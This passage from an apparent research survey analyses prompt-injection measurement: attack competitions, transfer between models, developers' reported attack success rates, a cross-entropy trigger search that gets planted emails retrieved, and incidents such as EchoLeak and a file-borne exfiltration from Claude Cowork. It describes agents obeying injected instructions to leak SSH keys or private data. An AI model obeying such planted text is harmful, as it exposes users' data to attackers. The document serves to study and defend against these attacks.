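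Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition, and Dziemian concludes that more effort always produced more of them. But many successes reused an idea, so the steady rate does not mean that participants kept finding new weaknesses at that rate. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and accounted for 63 of the successful attacks the researchers analysed.

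### Transfer from strong models to weak ones

Gray Swan reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5.

A payload that works against the strongest model may therefore work against many others. The evidence comes from only 44 attacks on Opus 4.5, and participants may have developed some of them on other models first, which would make transfer look easier than it is.

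*APort Vault* (2026) reports results less favourable to attackers. Its developers replayed 2,809 attacks on payment agents against 14 models, leaving out tests in which the prompt told the model to comply. Only 83 attacks caused a forbidden transfer on any model, 43 of those worked on just one, and none worked on more than five. Unlike Gray Swan's set, this one included attacks that had not already succeeded. Changing the model might stop a known attack, but the developers warn that it gives no general protection.

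### Old attacks on new models

By autumn 2026, less than 1% of the attacks replayed from the competition worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models, according to Kurakin and colleagues. TechFeed's summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 5 describes a related benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Opus 5 failed 0.2% of the time after one attempt and 2.0% after 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic adopted this benchmark because its models had nearly saturated an older one.

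This is progress, because an attacker can no longer expect a known payload to work. But replaying old payloads tests a model less thoroughly than a new competition would, partly because the attack is static. The participants fitted their wording to earlier models' responses, and a new model may have different weaknesses that the old payloads miss.

The mix of attacks also affects the measured success rate. Gray Swan's set contains 344 attacks that beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 that beat Claude Opus 4.5, so a strong model mostly faces attacks that worked on weaker ones. Only 2.5% of the full set worked on Opus 4.5, although new attacks had broken it in about a third of the scenarios. The 2.5% rate includes the 44 attacks that had already beaten Opus 4.5, at least half of which worked again.

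Developers may also have trained on the attacks. Gray Swan gave the participating developers the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones. Reflection, which builds open models, states in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it used prompt injection scenarios from Gray Swan in training. This doesn't establish that a particular model learned the replayed payloads, but a developer would have to rule that out before treating a low score as evidence of general resistance.

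Replays can exaggerate success too. *CT0* (2026) reports a replay of 89 released attacks on small models. In one scenario, the automatic check recorded a match even after the researchers replaced the payload with neutral text, because the agent performed the listed action for some other reason.

Replayed attacks can still expose weaknesses that earlier benchmarks missed, as they did when Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from their email competition on models that participants had never attacked. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 22.8% on GPT-5. They also succeeded 32% of the time on Meta-SecAlign-70B, where attacks in earlier benchmarks had succeeded less than 5% of the time. A low success rate on a replay does not show that a model has no weaknesses left. Kurakin and colleagues' swarm still broke about a third of its scenarios on Gemini 4 Argon,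 though with harmless goals.

### Human and automated attackers

Gray Swan's prizes came to less than $5 per successful attack. The full cost was higher, because that figure excludes the participants' unpaid time, the organisers' work and the cost of running the models. Time is a clearer disadvantage, since the competition took three weeks, while universal TAP took a few hours to produce a payload. Developers can also repeat an automated search whenever they change a model. GPT-Red has beaten human attackers in one comparison.

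People have so far produced more varied attacks than reinforcement learning, which often settles on one pattern. When Abdelnabi and colleagues grouped their 208,095 texts by similarity, the largest groups contained only 1,000 to 3,000 each.

The attacks were less varied than the number of participants suggests, because the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity in Gray Swan's competition. One person wrote all the attacks based on the simulation template. Inviting hundreds of people may help mainly by raising the chance that one of them finds an idea that works widely.

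Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort successful human attacks into 12 types and write 500 new attacks based on them, without feedback from the target models. The new attacks succeeded 18% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 2% against GPT-5.2. A search that revised the failed attacks might succeed more often.

Nobody can repeat a competition exactly, because the participants change and learn, but other researchers can reuse its records if the organisers release them. Microsoft and its partners published every submission. Gray Swan published its test software but only the 95 attacks mentioned earlier, none of which transferred to a closed model. Gray Swan chose these attacks because they were safe to release, so they are a weak test of closed models and poor evidence of how often attacks transfer in general.

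### Effects of the participants and rules

The participants chose to enter, so they may not be representative of real attackers, and nobody knows how their skills compare with those of criminals or professional security testers. They also chose what to attack, but Gray Swan hid the models' names and most models attracted between 130 and 160 people, which makes the ranking of models fairer.

Prizes influence which attacks people look for. LLMail-Inject paid more for early solutions and harder levels, so teams had reason to perfect an attack on one level and then reuse it on others. Neither competition measured which attacks would be most profitable for real attackers, who choose their own goals and may face consequences if caught.

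Gray Swan's researchers overstate their results when they call them an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single-turn attack. They reason that participants had more information than most outsiders would, but successes were still accumulating when the competition ended, and a better-funded attacker could have continued. The competition also switched off the developers' external filters where it could, and most models ran without the extended reasoning that many products use. The rates apply to models under these test conditions, and a finished product could do better or worse.

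## Developers' own measurements and attacks on deployed systems

AI companies test their models before release with attacks from public competitions and with their own automated attackers. They can also run the same test with a product's safeguards on and off, which outsiders usually cannot do. The systems they test are closer to what customers use than those in most laboratory experiments, but each company chooses which tests to run and which results to publish.

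The table shows results for Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents.

| Model | Setting | Attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser | Adaptive search; each attack counts separately | 8.0% without safeguards, 1.4% with them |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | One attempt | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
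| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | Gray Swan's adaptive attack tool, one attempt | 7.03% without safeguards, 2.09% with them |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | 129 scenarios | 3.70% without safeguards, 0% with them |
| GPT-6 Astra | Third-party content | GPT-Red; each query counts separately | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Coding, computer use and other tools | Competition attacks, 15 attempts | 8.5% with safeguards |

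### Anthropic

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model performed about as well as or better than Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. Anthropic adds that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. In tests without the product's safeguards, it also refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. Such requests are misuse rather than injection, but a more compliant model may also be less resistant to harmful injected instructions.

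The Opus 5 browser figures come from The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). The safeguards in that test, which Anthropic calls Auto Mode, have two layers. One looks for injections in the content Claude reads, and the other, a classifier, reviews risky actions before they run. An attack succeeds only if the model follows the injected instructions and neither layer stops it.

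The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its title on a test in which no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. That result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% (3/129). VentureBeat reports that for Opus 4.8, Anthropic had professional testers attack 129 web environments kept out of the model's training. If Anthropic reused their payloads on Opus 5, the newer model faced a static attack, and the result is weaker evidence than if the testers had written new attacks against it.

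The benefit of safeguards varies widely. They cut the single-attempt ASR on Opus 4.8 in coding by 70%. They cut the ASR by only 27% on Opus 4.6 in computer use, where the attacker had 200 attempts, according to a separate VentureBeat article. The models and settings differ, but a persistent attacker would probably find more gaps in a safeguard. Some safeguards also work much better than others. Anthropic reports that the first set for its browser agent lowered the ASR on Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while an improved set lowered it to 1.4%.

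With Opus 5.5, Anthropic introduced a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run. It also released an open-source sandbox, an isolated environment that customers' security teams can inspect, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR as outside testers of the model, though not specifically of its resistance to injection.

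### OpenAI

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two main injection tests, one of which uses GPT-Red, an attacker that OpenAI trained through self-play. Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's failure rate was therefore 0.21%, about one eighteenth of Sol's 3.77%.

Gray Swan ran the other test, using 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions. The attackers' goals included stealing or destroying data and making unauthorised payments. With safeguards on, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, averaged across goals, was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, these figures would correspond to 0.59% and 2.08% per attempt. On that assumption, the failure rate fell by a factor of 3.5, compared with 18 against GPT-Red.

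OpenAI extended the GPT-Red approach to make Astra resistant, so the model may be best protected against the kind of attack GPT-Red writes. This is only one possible reason for the gap, because the two tests also differ in their tasks and success criteria.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that the two smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, had slightly lower failure rates than Sol against GPT-Red, at 3.32% and 2.94% respectively. But 69.6% of the payloads from Yin and colleagues' small attacker, which had trained against Luna, worked on Luna. Although the tasks were different, the contrast shows that a model's average failure rate against one attacker is a poor guide to its failure rate against another. TechRepublic also cautions that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in a real product.

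A third relevant test works much like an indirect injection, although OpenAI reports it as a measure of alignment. An agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board, where planted messages encouraged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI repeatedly revised the scenario to provoke this behaviour, so 52% is not an estimate of how often it happens in normal use.

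### Google

Google published a safety report for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. According to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the model carried out instructions hidden in web pages, code or email in 0.7% of cases in Google's tests. The article doesn't identify the attacker or give the number of attempts, so the figure is hard to interpret.

Kurakin and colleagues, also at Google, used a swarm of attacking agents that broke 34% of scenarios on Argon with up to 320 queries each, equivalent to a constant success rate of about 0.13% per query. Argon did worse in Google's other tests than against the swarm if the 0.7% is also a rate per query, but far better if it is the share of scenarios that broke after hundreds of queries. The attack goals and safeguards may also have differed between the tests, since the swarm pursued harmless goals on a model without its external defences.

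In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi called the model's resistance to injection "world class" after reading Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). He also complained that he often could not tell what the report's scores meant, and that Google compared Argon with different older models on different measures, so that Argon always came out ahead.

### Why the figures do not form a ranking

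GPT-5.6 Sol's ASR was 20.0% in Anthropic's comparison and 27.0% in OpenAI's, although both used attacks from Gray Swan's competitions and allowed 15 attempts. Anthropic's set had 1,130 attacks and OpenAI's had 1,810. OpenAI also warns that its results for older models may come from later versions of those models. Because Sol's own results differ by seven percentage points, a similar gap between two models tested separately could come from the tests rather than the models.

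The developers' figures are some evidence that Opus 5 resists known attacks better than Astra. Opus 5 had an ASR of 2.0% in Anthropic's comparison, and Astra had one of 8.5% in OpenAI's. Sol's ASR was lower on Anthropic's set than on OpenAI's. If Astra's were lower in the same proportion, it would be about 6.3%, still three times Opus 5's. But the mix of attacks affects each model differently, and the companies may have trained on different past attacks, so the order could change against new ones.

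Even one company's figures can be hard to compare over time. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in a coding environment without safeguards, yet single attempts against Opus 4.8, a later model, succeeded 7.03% of the time in coding. The difference seems more likely to come from a harder test than a weaker model. Companies replace tests once their models do too well on them, and OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests for this reason.

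A low average can also include a scenario in which attacks often succeed. Opus 5's 2.0% is an average over 28 scenarios, and it would be the same if attacks succeeded 56% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 27. A company whose agent does the kind of work in that one scenario would be badly exposed.

The companies also count success differently. Anthropic's adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each browser environment, but the 1.4% attack success rate for Opus 4.5 with safeguards is the share of individual attacks that succeeded. The share of environments in which at least one attack succeeded could be much higher.

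### Getting the agent to read the payload

Anthropic calculated the Opus 4.5 figures only from attacks that the agent encountered. Most laboratory experiments make sure that the agent reads the payload, but the risk from a planted text also depends on whether the agent ever finds it:

P(hijack) = P(agent reads the payload) × P(agent obeys, having read it)

Chang, Bao and colleagues studied the first of these probabilities in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security 2026). Suppose the student asks the tutoring assistant to summarise emails about cancelled lessons. An embedding model turns the question and each email into a list of numbers, and the software gives the assistant only the emails whose numbers are most similar to the question's (the top five in this study). An email that contains only an order to log a heart rate has little in common with the question, so real emails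 about cancellations will outrank it.

The researchers tested 11 collections of documents from BEIR, a standard benchmark for search systems, on subjects including news, finance and science. Ordinary injection text never reached the agent when users asked natural questions, whatever the size of the collection. Earlier experiments had avoided this problem, for example by having the user ask about the latest email, which was the attacker's.

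Chang and colleagues therefore split the planted text into two parts. A short trigger fragment moves the text up the search ranking, and an attack fragment carries the instruction. If x is the trigger, its score is

score(x) = similarity between the question and (x + attack fragment)

The attacker cannot see the other documents, and so does not know what score would be high enough. The search just makes the score as high as it can, using a procedure called the cross-entropy method:

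1. At the start, every token in the vocabulary is equally likely at each position in the trigger.
2. The software draws a batch of random triggers and uses the embedding model to score each one.
3. It keeps the best-scoring fraction of the batch.
4. It makes the tokens in those triggers more likely at the same positions, then draws a new batch.

The update in the last step is

new probability = (1 − α) × old probability + α × share of the best triggers that have the token in that position

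For example, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token starts with a probability of 0.002%. If a token appears in a given position in 20% of the best triggers and α is 0.5, its probability there rises to about 10%, so it will appear often in the next batch. This method needs far fewer scores than the 500,000 it would take to try every token at every position of a ten-token trigger. Chang and colleagues prove that the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size, but the proof assumes that each token contributes to the score separately, which is at best approximately true of real embedding models.

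Triggers as short as ten tokens got the planted text retrieved almost every time across the 11 collections and eight embedding models. Finding a trigger cost as little as $0.21 per user question with OpenAI's embedding models. The search sends no queries to the target agent, so it leaves no failed attempts for the victim to notice.

The researchers also tested the whole attack. The user asked for a summary of emails on a common topic, and one planted email led a group of agents running on GPT-4o to send out SSH keys, which give access to other computers. The success rate was over 80% according to the paper's abstract, but up to 80% according to its introduction. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the trigger doesn't make a model more likely to follow injected instructions. The attack would therefore seldom succeed on a newer model that rarely follows such instructions, even if the planted email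 were always retrieved.

The attacker also has to anticipate the user's question and know which embedding model the software uses. The question may not be very hard to anticipate, because people ask their assistants many predictable things. In LLMail-Inject, Microsoft's email competition, at most about 9,000 of the 370,724 submissions in the first phase failed because the assistant's search missed them. The 370,724 submissions include levels where the assistant always received the email, but the result suggests that people can often get a text retrieved from a small inbox without running this kind of search. Getting one retrieved from a collection of millions of documents is harder.

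In the combined payload, the attack fragment can be an ordinary sentence, but the trigger probably looks like a string of unrelated words, because the search draws each token separately and does not reward fluency. A perplexity filter that averages over a whole email could easily miss ten such tokens. Chang and colleagues report that the defences they tried did not prevent retrieval and that adapted versions of the attack got past them.

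Some attackers never face this barrier. A hostile MCP provider returns the payload whenever the agent calls its tool, and a user may open the attacker's file or web page directly.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Chang and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, as evidence that the threat extends to real products. An attacker could plant instructions in an email and extract sensitive data without interacting directly with the user. Unlike a benchmark result, this case shows that a complete commercial product, with its own search system, permissions and safeguards, was open to attack.

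The security firm PromptArmor (not the defence of the same name) also attacked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with a user's files, by hiding a payload in a file that looked harmless. According to a second-hand account by SuperAlign, Cowork then sent private data out through an approved connection, so the sandbox did not stop it. The attack worked with several Claude models and without the user's explicit approval. SuperAlign describes no automated search, and the payload seems to have escaped notice mainly because it was hidden from the user. The attack also exposes a weakness in action-level defences, because a list of approved destinations gives no protection if an attacker can collect data from one of them.

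Kurakin and colleagues note that attackers are not always criminals. Some researchers have put instructions in their own papers telling AI reviewers to write favourable reviews. The model doesn't have to retrieve the paper, because the reviewer gives it to the model. But counting such papers would show only how often researchers tried this, not how many reviews changed. Counting payloads on public websites would have the same limitation, and agents might never retrieve many of them.

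None of these cases gives a success rate. A disclosed flaw shows that at least one attack worked, but not how many attempts failed first or how many other attackers found the same flaw. Unnoticed attacks are also missing from the record, and Lee and colleagues' experiments suggest they could be common, since most successful attacks on some models left no sign in the agent's reply. A small number of known incidents is therefore weak evidence that attacks are rare.

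Companies know more about attacks on their products than they publish. Google, for example, has specialist teams run simulated attacks on its Workspace products, such as email and documents, and finds new attacks through outside programmes. It describes its combination of model training, detectors and system-level safeguards as a way to make attacks more difficult and expensive and to push attackers towards methods that are easier to detect. A product can achieve this even if an attacker with enough time and money can still succeed.
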